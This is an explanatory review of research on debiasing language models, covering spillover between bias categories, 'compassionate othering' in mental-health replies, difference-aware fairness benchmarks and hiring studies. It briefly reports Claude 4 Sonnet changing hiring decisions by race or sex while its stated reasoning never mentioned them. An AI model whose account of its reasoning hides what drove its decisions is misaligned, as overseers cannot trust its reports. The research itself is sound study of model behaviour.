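The ICAT score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the interventions. Scores for the other three kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5% of 480 tests. On average, interventions against racial bias lowered the score for race by 1.7 points and the score for profession by 3.2. Interventions against bias about professions also lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.2 points.

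ICAT can fall because a model has become less coherent, even if no prejudice has grown. A model with an LMS of 95 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 76. If debiasing lowers SS to 55 but also lowers LMS to 80, ICAT falls to 72, although the model favours stereotypes less often than before. The 31.5% therefore mixes cases in which another prejudice grew with cases in which the model only became less coherent, so it does not prove that reducing one prejudice makes others worse.

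The stereotype score alone shows more clearly what the techniques did to their targets. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of runs, but its effects varied widely between models, and its training had used StereoSet items. The prompt lowered the score in 45% of runs, and the two ways of altering internal activity lowered it in 42.5% and 35%. Chand and colleagues also plotted the change in score on the target against the change on other dimensions. In many runs, stereotyping fell on the target but rose on another dimension. This is evidence of spillover, though the overall percentages don't measure how common it is.

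Critics have found spelling and grammar errors in StereoSet, as well as stereotypes that seem harmless or make sense only in some English-speaking cultures. Religion and gender, where spillover looked strongest, have the fewest items. Religion has only 78, so one changed answer shifts its stereotype score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for race, which has 976. The score also pools groups, so developers can't tell from it which group gained and which lost, much as with δ. A model that accepted every stereotype about Muslims and rejected every stereotype about Christians could still get a perfect 50 if the items were evenly divided between the two.

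Spillover can also be helpful. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, trained five small English and French models to make the same predictions when only the group mentioned in a prompt changed, though this may not be the right goal in every situation. The training covered gender and race, but the researchers tested all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that also compares stereotyped with less stereotyped sentences and has an ideal score of 50. In their published results, 26 of the 35 scores for untargeted categories (seven per model) moved closer to 50 and nine moved further away.

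The nine include some serious failures. When CamemBERT, a French model, was debiased for gender and race, its score for disability rose from 62 to 77, which means much more stereotyping of disabled people. In TinyBERT, an English model, the score for sexual orientation rose from 48 to 65. Some of the apparent improvements also overshot. BERT's score for religion fell from 71 to 44, which is closer to 50 but below it. Lan and colleagues stress the improvements and conclude that different biases are probably connected inside a model.

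Their data are compatible with Chand and colleagues' if those connections can have either good or bad effects. An intervention on race also changes what the model has learned to associate with race, which may reduce bias about religion in one model and increase bias about disability in another. A better average doesn't help disabled users if the training reduced stereotypes about class but increased those about disability.

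### Damage to the whole model

In some experiments, debiasing mainly harms the model's ability to write and reason. This loss of quality is not direct evidence of how debiasing affects marginalised groups.

Prama and colleagues traced "us versus them" bias to particular connections inside four models. Their prompts combined an identity with a sentence to complete, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They replaced the identity with the meaningless word "abc" and estimated how much each connection contributed to the resulting change in positive and negative words. To check the estimate, they ran the original prompt but gave the most important connections the signals from the "abc" version. This disruption of the top 1% of connections, described earlier, lowered the bias score more than disrupting random connections did.

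Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with general ability, because the disruption also made the models much worse at ordinary language tasks. Their control condition makes this less certain, since disrupting random connections was about as destructive. In Llama-2 7B, performance on a test of choosing sensible continuations fell by 64% when they disrupted the bias-related connections and by 66% when they disrupted random ones. In GPT-2 Large, the random disruption did more damage on every test. The simplest explanation is that overwriting 1% of a model's connections severely damages it, wherever they are. The experiment also covers 165 identities, including Muslims, refugees, nurses and Yankees fans, so its overall score can't show whether any marginalised group ended up better or worse off.

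Developers can avoid most of this damage. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented BiasUnlearn, which trains a model on several objectives at once. One lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences, another raises the probability of sentences that contradict the stereotypes, and a third penalises changes in the model's predictions on unrelated text. To keep the model from developing the opposite bias, the method monitors the stereotype score for each category during training and swaps the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences if the score drops below 50.

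The table compares it with two other methods, using Liu and colleagues' results on StereoSet:

| Method | Mistral-7B: SS (ideal 50) | Mistral-7B: change in LMS | Llama-3 8B: SS (ideal 50) | Llama-3 8B: change in LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | – | 67.7 | – |
| Self-Debias (instructions in the prompt) | 54.5 | −33.0 | 57.5 | −35.8 |
| BiasEdit | 45.9 | −13.6 | 45.2 | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | −1.4 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

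BiasUnlearn brought both models close to the ideal with almost no loss of coherence, and the models also improved on CrowS-Pairs. When Liu and colleagues removed one of its safeguards, the sentences that contradict stereotypes, the language modelling score of GPT-2 Large dropped to 58, compared with 93 for the full method. With the full method, chat versions of Mistral and Llama-3 lost only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10 on a test of conversation. Lan and colleagues' method also did little harm, lowering BERT's average on a set of language tasks from 79.2 to 79.1.

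These results show that debiasing doesn't have to make a model much worse. They don't show that the harms to marginalised groups have gone away, because the tests measure different things. Liu and colleagues trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another, and their procedure uses the stereotype score as a guide, so it was designed to produce a score near 50. Their benchmarks don't measure whether the model became worse at reading African American English. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets leave out many countries, ethnicities and religions, and that adjusting one bias also shifts related ones.

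### Better descriptions without better service

In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that correcting how a model describes a group does not necessarily improve how well it serves the group's members. They use "association bias" to mean the links a model has learned between words for a group and other words, such as "woman" and "nurse". They use "empirical fairness" to mean that the model works equally well for users from different groups.

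They illustrate this with an imaginary country that has four regions. Northerners complain about easterners, easterners about westerners, westerners about southerners and southerners about northerners. Nobody mentions their own region. A program trained to detect the mood of messages will learn "northern" as a negative word. A developer who considers this unfair to northerners makes the word neutral. The change doesn't improve the program's accuracy on northerners' messages, since they never use the word, but it reduces its accuracy on southerners' messages, because the word was a clue that they were complaining.

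The correction would help northerners as users only if they used the word "northern" more often or differently than other people. Cabello and colleagues call the belief that groups use the words for themselves in this way the in-group affinity assumption, and they collect examples where it fails. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that the writer is a young woman. If a model has a distorted idea of those names, correcting it will mainly help the model understand young women, not pop stars. Reclaimed insults such as "queer" are an exception, since group members may use them differently from outsiders. Even then, debiasing the word may not help the group, because the model has probably learned the majority's usage.

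The thought experiment shows only that describing a group fairly and serving it well need not go together. Cabello and colleagues tested whether they do in practice by measuring both in 13 models from the BERT era. For description, they used three measures of how strongly each model linked sixty occupations with men or women. For service, they compared how often the word a model chose to fill a gap in a sentence matched the choices of male volunteers and of female volunteers. They found no consistent relationship between description and service. RoBERTa-base, for instance, was among the most biased by one of the three measures but treated men and women almost equally on the gap-filling test.

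This is weak evidence that the two are independent. With 13 models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.55 to stand out from chance, and the researchers report only the sign of each correlation. The three measures of bias often disagreed, and noisy measures tend to hide any real relationship. The difference in service between men and women was also small in every model, at most 1.6 points. Still, the common assumption that better descriptions bring better service needed evidence, and Cabello and colleagues found none.

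The experiments on African American English are more persuasive because how well the models handled the dialect and how well they treated its users changed in opposite directions. Detoxification reduced the abuse that GPT-2 produced but made the model worse at following the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted text in African American English better but had stronger negative stereotypes about the people who write it. A larger model might therefore have interpreted a Black user's messages more accurately while stereotyping her more negatively for writing in the dialect.

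## Can a more empathetic answer still misrepresent the person it addresses?

A chatbot can reply warmly to someone in distress and still misrepresent them by guessing the cause of their distress from their identity. Several recent models do this more often when the person mentions a marginalised identity. Common measures of empathy are poorly suited to detecting this mistake, and some may give replies that make it higher scores.

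### From too little warmth to the wrong explanation

Earlier research on chatbots and mental health examined the simpler question of whether some users get less empathy than others. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) collected posts from 26 mental health forums on Reddit, had GPT-4 guess each writer's race, and scored GPT-4's replies for empathy on the EPITOME scales. Depending on the prompt, replies to writers labeled Black scored 2% to 15% lower than replies to writers labeled White or of unknown race, and replies to writers labeled Asian scored 5% to 17% lower. Human replies on the forums showed a similar pattern.

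Black and White writers may have posted about different things, so this comparison can't show that race caused the gap. Gabriel and colleagues therefore took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and added a clue, such as "I am a 32yo Black woman". GPT-4's average scores ranged only from 0.47 to 0.55. But the lowest was for posts whose writer said she was a Black woman and the highest for posts whose writer said she was a White woman, so such a small test doesn't rule out a real gap.

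Gabriel and colleagues tried five prompts, and only the one that told the model to use the writer's race, gender and age left no statistically significant racial difference in GPT-4's replies. The results for two other models were mixed. They did not check how GPT-4 used the information, and it could have raised its scores partly by making assumptions about the writers.

### The same post with one sentence added

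Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for such assumptions directly in *CompAlssionate Other* by measuring identity attribution, which means explaining a person's distress by their social identity when the person has not done so.

They used 654 Reddit posts by people with suicidal thoughts, 153 Reddit posts about loneliness or feeling unloved with no suicidal content, and 500 posts about self-harm from another collection. None of the posts mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status. The researchers made 16 versions of each:

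- Nine began with a marginalised identity, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm an immigrant".
- Four began with a majority identity: straight, cisgender, White or Christian.
- Two began "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", to show the effect of disclosing anything at all.
- One had no added sentence.

Six models answered every version under two prompts, producing about 250,000 replies. One prompt was just a request for a kind, clear and helpful answer. The other contained detailed instructions that the researchers developed with clinicians. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged the replies.

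Under the simple prompt, the identity sentence made little difference to safety. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most two percentage points in all but one comparison. Each model also recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources at nearly the same rate for both groups. These rates differed greatly between models. Phi-4-mini recognised the risk in about 50% of cases and Gemini-3.8-Flash in 96% to 98%.

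The explanations for the distress changed more. Gemini attributed distress to identity in 4.6% of replies to marginalised writers and 0.5% of replies to majority writers on the suicidal Reddit posts, and in 8.7% and 0.3% on the self-harm posts. Qwen3.5-9B had almost identical results, and three other models showed smaller differences in the same direction. Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity, but it also overlooked half of the suicide risk, so its replies may contain little about the writer's situation at all.

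Gemini also had the fewest replies with problems on a general 29-item checklist of risks in mental health support. A developer choosing among these models by the usual safety measures might well pick Gemini, even though it was one of the two whose replies most often blamed identity.

Attribution was about three times as common on the posts without suicidal content, at 5.8% across all models compared with 1.9% on the suicidal posts from Reddit. A reply to someone in crisis probably spends more of its length on immediate safety and less on causes. The table gives the results for selected identities, averaged over the six models:

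| Identity in the added sentence | Attribution: suicidal posts | Attribution: loneliness posts | Attribution: self-harm posts | Offered a resource for that group (range over the three sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 14.3% | 11.4% | 0.8–4.0% |
| Trans | 3.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 13.5–27.5% |
| Black | 2.1% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 3.5–11.6% |
| Disabled | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.7–2.3% |
| Latino | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.5–1.7% |
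| Muslim | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 4.2–15.5% |
| White | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0–0.2% |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini linked their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of its replies to the suicidal posts and 34% of its replies to the self-harm posts. Yet on both sets, the models rarely offered immigrants a resource meant for them, while they often directed LGBTQ+ writers to services such as the Trevor Project or Trans Lifeline. On the loneliness posts, immigrants were offered group-specific resources slightly more often than Black writers were. By contrast, the models offered Muslim writers such resources fairly often and hardly ever linked their distress to their religion.

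An empathetic reply can attribute a problem to someone and leave out one they described, as one pair of replies shows. The writer had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts, was recovering from surgery, and was worried about rent and a relationship. When the post began "I'm White", the model acknowledged the surgery, the depression, the money worries and the relationship. When it began "I'm an immigrant", the model produced nearly the same sentence but replaced the money worries with the writer's immigration status, although the post mentioned no trouble over immigration.

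### Sympathy for a type of person

Goel and colleagues call this pattern "compassionate othering". Othering means treating people as outsiders and defining them by the characteristic that sets them apart. It is much harder to recognise when it comes with concern than when it is hostile.

The phrase comes from *Compassionate Othering* (Bauer, Wienke and Führer, 2024), a study in which 124 German medical students finished a story about a 22-year-old man who visits a doctor with abdominal pain. Some were told in the opening that he had fled to Germany a year earlier. The fictional medical students in the stories were twice as likely to be friendly towards the refugee as towards the other patient, and only the other patient was ever portrayed as difficult.

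But the refugee's illness usually came from his past. When the pain had a psychological cause, the other patient's was stress at work, school or university, while the refugee's was his flight, his trauma or his difficulties in Germany. Presumably the refugee could also have been stressed by exams. He also received a diagnosis less often, in about half of the stories compared with more than 80% for the other patient.

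Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that fiction does not show how the students would treat a real patient. They also point out that "refugee" was the only distinctive fact in either opening, so the students may have used it because there was little else to use. Giving the other patient a hobby would have made the comparison fairer. Goel and colleagues' experiment provides a fairer comparison by including student and teacher versions. Being a student can be stressful, but the models blamed the writer's being a student or a teacher in at most 1.4% of replies, so they were not treating every opening disclosure as a likely cause.

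### Where the stock explanation might come from

A model may have learned about a group mainly from what outsiders write. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants* that this follows from how models are trained. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so a phrase such as "a blind person" is often a better sign that the text is about blind people than that a blind person wrote it.

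To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people and compared their answers with those of four models told to adopt one of 16 identities. Some participants described their own group's experience or opinions, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. When asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in America, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true for non-binary people in 16 of 24. Asked for its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

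White people had the highest count, 23 of 24, so dominant groups are affected too. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, which leaves others to discuss it. They think the harm is greater for groups that others have historically spoken for, as when relatives of autistic people press for medical treatment while autistic people themselves ask for accommodation and less stigma.

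The models also flattened groups, making their members sound more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers per group to each question and found less variety in the models' answers than in people's on nearly every measure. The models tended to describe non-binary life as a struggle to have one's pronouns respected, whereas the non-binary participants disagreed about pronouns and used different ones. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours the most common story about a group.

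Using names associated with Black Americans instead of the label "Black" often brought answers closer to what Black participants wrote. Making the models' word choice more random did not make their answers as varied as people's, and GPT-4 became incoherent before reaching that point. These models date from 2023, and the experiment assigned identities to the models rather than to their users. The mechanism would still explain why the word "immigrant" so readily leads models to bring up immigration problems, though nobody has tested that link.

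### How an empathy score can reward a wrong guess

Gabriel and colleagues used EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). Its interpretation scale gives a score of 1 (weak) to "I understand how you feel" and 2 (strong) to a reply that names an inferred feeling or experience, such as "This must be terrifying".

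The definition does not require the inference to be right. A reply to a lonely Black writer about the pressure on Black people to be strong names an inferred experience, so it could earn full marks even if the writer was lonely because a friend had died. Goel and colleagues suggest that some improvements in measured empathy towards marginalised users may consist of interpretations like this. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not score their replies with EPITOME, so they have not shown that replies with attributions score higher.

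Under other scoring instructions, too, a reply can score well on empathy while misrepresenting the person. *REALTALK* (2025) credits a reply for interpretation when it contains "conjectures or speculations" about the person's experiences. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) instructs its judge not to confuse empathy with correctness. Separating the two is sensible if evaluators also measure whether the reply describes the person accurately.

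Automatic scorers may not detect the error even when the definition would allow it. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, built a scorer that was given only the reply, without the message it answered, and it did about as well as earlier systems on standard benchmarks. When they changed the message in a way that altered the reply's meaning, existing systems still labelled the reply empathetic. A scorer that makes so little use of the original message is unlikely to detect whether the writer mentioned immigration or rent.

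EPITOME can still be useful. On a large peer-support platform, Sharma and colleagues found that replies with strong expressions of empathy received 45% more likes from the people seeking help than replies with none. Questions can also score well under the framework. "Are you feeling alone right now?" gets the top score for exploration, so a model could score well by asking an immigrant whether their status has anything to do with their distress, without assuming the answer.

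### What the clinicians' instructions changed

The instructions that Goel and colleagues developed with clinicians reduced identity attribution across the six models, from 1.9% to 0.3% of replies to marginalised writers on the suicidal Reddit posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm posts. With these instructions, the models offered crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies, and the share of replies with any problem on the risk checklist fell to between 1% and 5%.

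The instructions do not mention identity. They require the model to judge how serious the danger is and then follow a script. If the writer is in crisis, the reply should stay under about 150 words, express concern, briefly validate the distress and direct the person to emergency help, without offering general advice or trying to solve problems. Most of the attribution probably disappeared because such a short reply has little room for explanation.

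The models also engaged less with identity in general, even where it would help, so a trans writer would probably be less likely to hear about a trans helpline. That loss may be worth accepting in an emergency, when a short reply matters most, but less so for someone who wants to talk about a lonely year. There was also little or no improvement for some people. For disabled writers on the suicidal posts, attribution fell only from 3.4% to 2.8% in Qwen and rose from 1.4% to 1.8% in MedGemma, a small medical model.

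### How far to trust the finding

Most replies contained no identity attribution, and some of the recorded cases may be errors. Gemini's rate was 1.7% even on suicidal posts with no added sentence, where the writer had disclosed no identity. Its rates on suicidal posts from bisexual and Muslim writers, 1.8% and 1.1%, are therefore no evidence of a problem. The rates for immigrant, trans and Black writers (14.4%, 6.9% and 5.2%) are far enough above 1.7% to be convincing.

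The judging model could also have missed some attributions. One of the researchers checked 50 replies and found an attribution in 24 of the 25 that the model had flagged and in none of the 25 that it had not. This is good evidence that flagged replies usually contain an attribution. But with only 25 unflagged replies checked, up to about 11% of all unflagged replies could plausibly contain one, so the true rates could be considerably higher.

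A smaller study with human coders, *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar asymmetry. The researchers put 50 real counselling questions to ChatGPT 5.3 in three versions, running each version three times. At least one of the three answers mentioned the writer's identity for 39 questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and two in the straight version. The coders judged the focus on identity unnecessary for nine questions in the LGBTQIA+ version and none in the straight version. One answer to a gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh included the claim that many gay men use humour as a shield. The practical advice was mostly similar across versions, but a lesbian mother who asked how to help her severely depressed daughter got comfort and an offer of advice later, instead of the advice itself.

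Defenders of the models could reply that people usually mention what they think is relevant. Someone who opens a plea for help with "I'm an immigrant" may be hinting at a cause, and a human listener might infer it. Both experiments put the identity in a separate sentence at the start, which probably encourages this reading more than a passing mention would. Discrimination does cause distress, and Goel and colleagues accept that such an attribution may be correct and may make the writer feel understood. But a hint is a reason to ask the writer about the cause. Established guidance on culturally informed care recommends drawing out patients' own explanations of their difficulties, and a model that attributes distress to immigration status when the writer attributed it to the rent overlooks the explanation already given.

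Neither team asked users what they thought of the replies. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of chatbot support for post-traumatic stress, offers only weak evidence. Non-White participants rated the models' empathy slightly higher than White participants did (3.81 versus 3.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but the differences were not statistically significant. People might also like a reply because they haven't noticed that it misdescribes them.

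Neither study tests whether debiasing has made models too quick to see people as marginalised. Goel and colleagues did not compare any model before and after debiasing, and the models could have learned to associate immigrants with hardship from their training text alone. The results also don't show that warmth towards marginalised users has improved since 2024. Gabriel and colleagues found large gaps only between real posts by different people. Their test with added identities, the one most like Goel and colleagues' experiment, found little variation even in 2024.

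## When should a model treat dominant and marginalised groups differently?

A model should treat groups differently when a fact, a law or an openly chosen value makes the right answer different for each group. Otherwise it should treat them alike. Many people on both sides of the debate could accept this rule, but they disagree about how often such differences matter and how far to trust a model to spot them.

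### One shop, two decisions

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness sometimes requires a model to tell groups apart. They illustrate this with a version of the following case. A clothing shop that forbids staff to wear anything on their heads uses a model to help with hiring. One applicant arrives in a baseball cap and another in a hijab. The model would be wrong to advise the manager to turn both away, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, which protects the hijab but not the cap. The model should still give the same answer to Emily and Lakisha if they send in identical CVs.

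The case for equal treatment, also called formal equality, is strongest when someone is handing out jobs, loans or care. Lakisha's race has no bearing on whether she can do the work, and a rule against using it protects her whether or not the employer means well. The rule is also easy to check, since a tester can swap the name and see whether the answer changes. And it doesn't require a developer to decide which groups deserve special consideration, a power that could later pass to someone with worse intentions.

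The rival view is that treating unequally placed groups identically can keep them unequal. The shop's rule formally applies to everyone but leaves some Muslim women without a job. The perspective-taking experiments also showed that the same exercise can help one side and not the other. Wang and colleagues add that ignoring race means ignoring the history behind present gaps, which makes it easier to blame those gaps on innate differences. In medicine, a model that ignores race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities. As a guide, Wang and colleagues suggest the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

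The two views have the same implications for much of the empathy gap. Under both, a model should not rate a woman's grief lower because she is Asian. They differ on cases like the letter from one refugee to another, where a shared background matters.

### What the older tests reward

Developers tend to debias towards whatever their tests measure, and most tests reward a model for ignoring groups. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and concluded that 32 (86%) did this. Their published table divides some benchmarks into parts and lists 32 such entries out of 40, so the true share may be closer to 80%. Only three benchmarks both required a model to recognise a difference between groups and made clear what counted as a right answer.

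Wang and colleagues divide tests by the kind of answer they require. A descriptive question has a factual answer, such as whether the US military draft applies to women. The answer to a normative question depends on a value, such as whether two equally qualified people should have the same chance of a loan. A correlation test compares how a model completes "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as". Such a test leaves open whether the output should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. More than half of the older tests were correlation tests, and the researchers left this kind out of their own.

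The researchers built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, 16,000 in all. Four are descriptive and cover the religious make-up of countries, who works in which occupations, US discrimination law, and religious persecution as grounds for asylum. Four are normative and cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In half of each benchmark the right answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both alike. For example, a White American should probably avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party, but a festival that needs a speaker on podcasting has no reason to prefer someone from either group. The questions are less varied than the total suggests, because many reword the same situation. The legal questions come from 66 situations in each half.

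### Two measures and a worked example

Wang and colleagues score a model in two ways. DiffAware is the share of questions on which the model picks the right group, among those where the difference matters. CtxtAware compares these correct answers with the occasions when the model singles out a group for no good reason:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where the difference between the groups matters, A is the number of answers that name the right group, B the number that name the wrong group, and C the number that treat the groups alike. On the remaining questions, D is the number of answers that wrongly name the first group, and E the number that wrongly name the second.

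Here are two invented models, each with 100 questions of both kinds:

| Model | A: right group | B: wrong group | C: treats alike, wrongly | D + E: names a group, wrongly | Treats alike, rightly | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 5 | 55 | 10 | 90 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Eager | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/180 = 0.50 |

The eager model scores far higher than the cautious model on DiffAware, but it names a group 90 times out of 100 whether or not the difference matters. It answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly, while the cautious model answers 130 correctly. A model can therefore score 0.50 on CtxtAware without distinguishing between the two kinds of question, even though random guessing would score only 0.33. Reporting DiffAware alone can make such a model seem able to tell when group differences matter.

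The measures also don't show how a model goes wrong. When a question is about a job in which Black Americans are underrepresented, a model that answers that White Americans should get extra help gets the same DiffAware score as one that answers that nobody should.

### What debiasing prompts do

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on popular older benchmarks, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but seldom passed 0.75 on either new measure, DiffAware or CtxtAware. Across the ten, more capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

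Newer models still do poorly on the normative questions. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran those four benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When it answered directly, its DiffAware score was 0.77 for affirmative action but only 0.40 for cultural appropriation, 0.27 for offensive statements and 0.17 for harmful assumptions.

Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing prompts from other researchers. One included a warning that it was illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. In three of the larger models, the prompts lowered DiffAware almost everywhere. The drop was much larger on normative questions, but factual answers also got worse. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could answer that neither sex was. Such answers disadvantage marginalised groups,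 because people need accurate figures to show that an inequality exists.

The prompts do have a benefit. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna the affirmative-action questions again, with an instruction to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes. DiffAware fell from 0.77 to 0.05, but the model no longer singled out a group on any question where it should have treated both alike. Overall accuracy fell only from 60% to 52%. The instruction mostly pushed the model towards answering "treat them the same", which is right half the time.

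The exception in Wang and colleagues' results was asylum, where debiasing prompts could raise DiffAware. A typical question asks who could more reasonably have claimed asylum in the United States because of persecution in Mexico: Catholics, Protestants or neither. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a model told to be less biased favours granting asylum to one group over denying it to both. "Neither" sounds harsh here, though it sounds fair in most of the other benchmarks. If they are right, the prompts made the model choose whichever answer seemed kinder, without improving its knowledge of persecution.

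### Asking first whether the difference matters

Zhang and colleagues doubt that models are unable to detect relevant differences between groups. They think a model often falls back on the easier rule of treating everyone alike because it has to do two hard things at once, decide whether a difference matters and work out what follows from it. Their remedy is to have the model first label whether group membership is relevant to the question, and only then answer it.

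They tested the two-stage method on ten models and the four normative benchmarks, and it had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations. The other methods included having the model answer directly, reconsider its first answer, read definitions of the two principles, or see two solved examples from the same benchmark.

The researchers also looked inside seven of the models for neurons whose activity changed with the label. Silencing 100 of these in each layer lowered DiffAware by about 14 percentage points, compared with about one point for random neurons, so these neurons do influence the answers. The result is weaker evidence for the theory that models substitute an easier question, although in six of the seven models the neurons linked to equal treatment were by default the more active ones on most questions.

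DiffAware flatters the method, much as it flatters the eager model in the invented table. Zhang and colleagues' published scores for affirmative action imply roughly these numbers of correct answers, out of 1,000 of each kind:

| Model | Difference matters: direct | Difference matters: two-stage | Difference doesn't matter: direct | Difference doesn't matter: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 514 | 866 | 778 | 134 |
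| GPT-5.6 Luna | 768 | 897 | 440 | 140 |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 791 | 985 | 630 |

GLM-5.1's overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 65% to exactly 50%, because it now recommended extra help for a group equally often whether or not that group was underrepresented. The two-stage method had higher overall accuracy than direct answering in 27 of the 40 combinations, but it did worse on cultural appropriation for seven of the ten models.

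Much of the problem arises in the first stage, where the models label each question. Eight of the ten models labelled more than 96% of the affirmative-action questions as cases where the difference matters, although it matters in only half of them. The models were still using a shortcut, but now to choose the label rather than the answer, and in the opposite direction. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it asked whether group membership was relevant and offered the labels "liberty" and "difference", and "difference" is the more natural way to say yes.

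Better labels don't always lead to better answers, either. When the researchers supplied correct labels, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on affirmative action rose from 52% to 86%. But on harmful assumptions and offensive statements, correct and incorrect labels often produced similar results. For offensive statements, Qwen3-8B's DiffAware was 0.05 with the correct labels and 0.11 with the wrong ones. Developers who adopt the method therefore need to check both the labels and the answers, and to include many questions where the groups should be treated alike.

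### Whose right answer?

A low score on a normative benchmark can mean that a model's answers conflict with the views of the people who wrote the benchmark. One question in DiffAware is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of management analysts from one of two racial groups. A model could accurately report how underrepresented Black Americans are in that job and still answer that no extra effort is needed, because it has learned the view, held by many people, that affirmative action is wrong. DiffAware would count that answer as a failure to recognise a difference.

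Cultural appropriation is just as disputed. In one item, a Turkish person and an atheist are going to a costume party, and the model has to decide who should avoid wearing a nazar, a charm against the evil eye. The official answer is the atheist. Some Turkish people, particularly Turkish atheists, would find that answer puzzling.

Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the benchmarks that match their own values, and they recommend against averaging the eight scores. They also point out that the older tests have values built in, such as one that assumes a person should be equally willing to date people of any age or gender. Equal treatment is a moral position too, though people rarely have to defend it as one. Separating descriptive from normative questions helps, because people who disagree about affirmative action can still agree on who works as a management analyst. Benchmarks can't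 determine who should settle the normative questions, which is a matter of participation and power.

Another objection is that treating groups differently can reinforce stereotypes. Wang and colleagues accept that, in the wrong situation, it presents group differences as fixed and legitimate. For example, some chatbots blamed immigrants' distress on their immigration status. A fact about a group can be true and still be poor evidence about one of its members. The questions in these benchmarks are mostly about groups, or about people identified only by their group, so a high score doesn't show that a model will take account of what an individual says.

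No simple instruction gets the balance right either. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to notice differences, DiffAware rose but CtxtAware fell.

### When a correction overshoots

In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. Adding variety is reasonable when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, since the request leaves race open. It makes no sense for German soldiers in 1943, and it also places members of persecuted groups among their persecutors. Wang and colleagues treat the episode as a failure to separate fair differentiation from harmful prejudice. The White House's 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* describes an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The two explanations are compatible, since in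 both a model applies a correction without checking whether the request already determines race or sex.

Hiring offers better evidence because researchers can change only the candidate's name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first confirmed that simple instructions against bias worked in simple tests. They then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. For the model Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

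The tilt was hard to detect or predict. Asking three leading models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed it, but it returned when the researchers told the models to be highly selective. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference. The main comparisons all included an instruction against bias, so they can't show whether such instructions cause the tilt or just fail to prevent it.

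*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, approved only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

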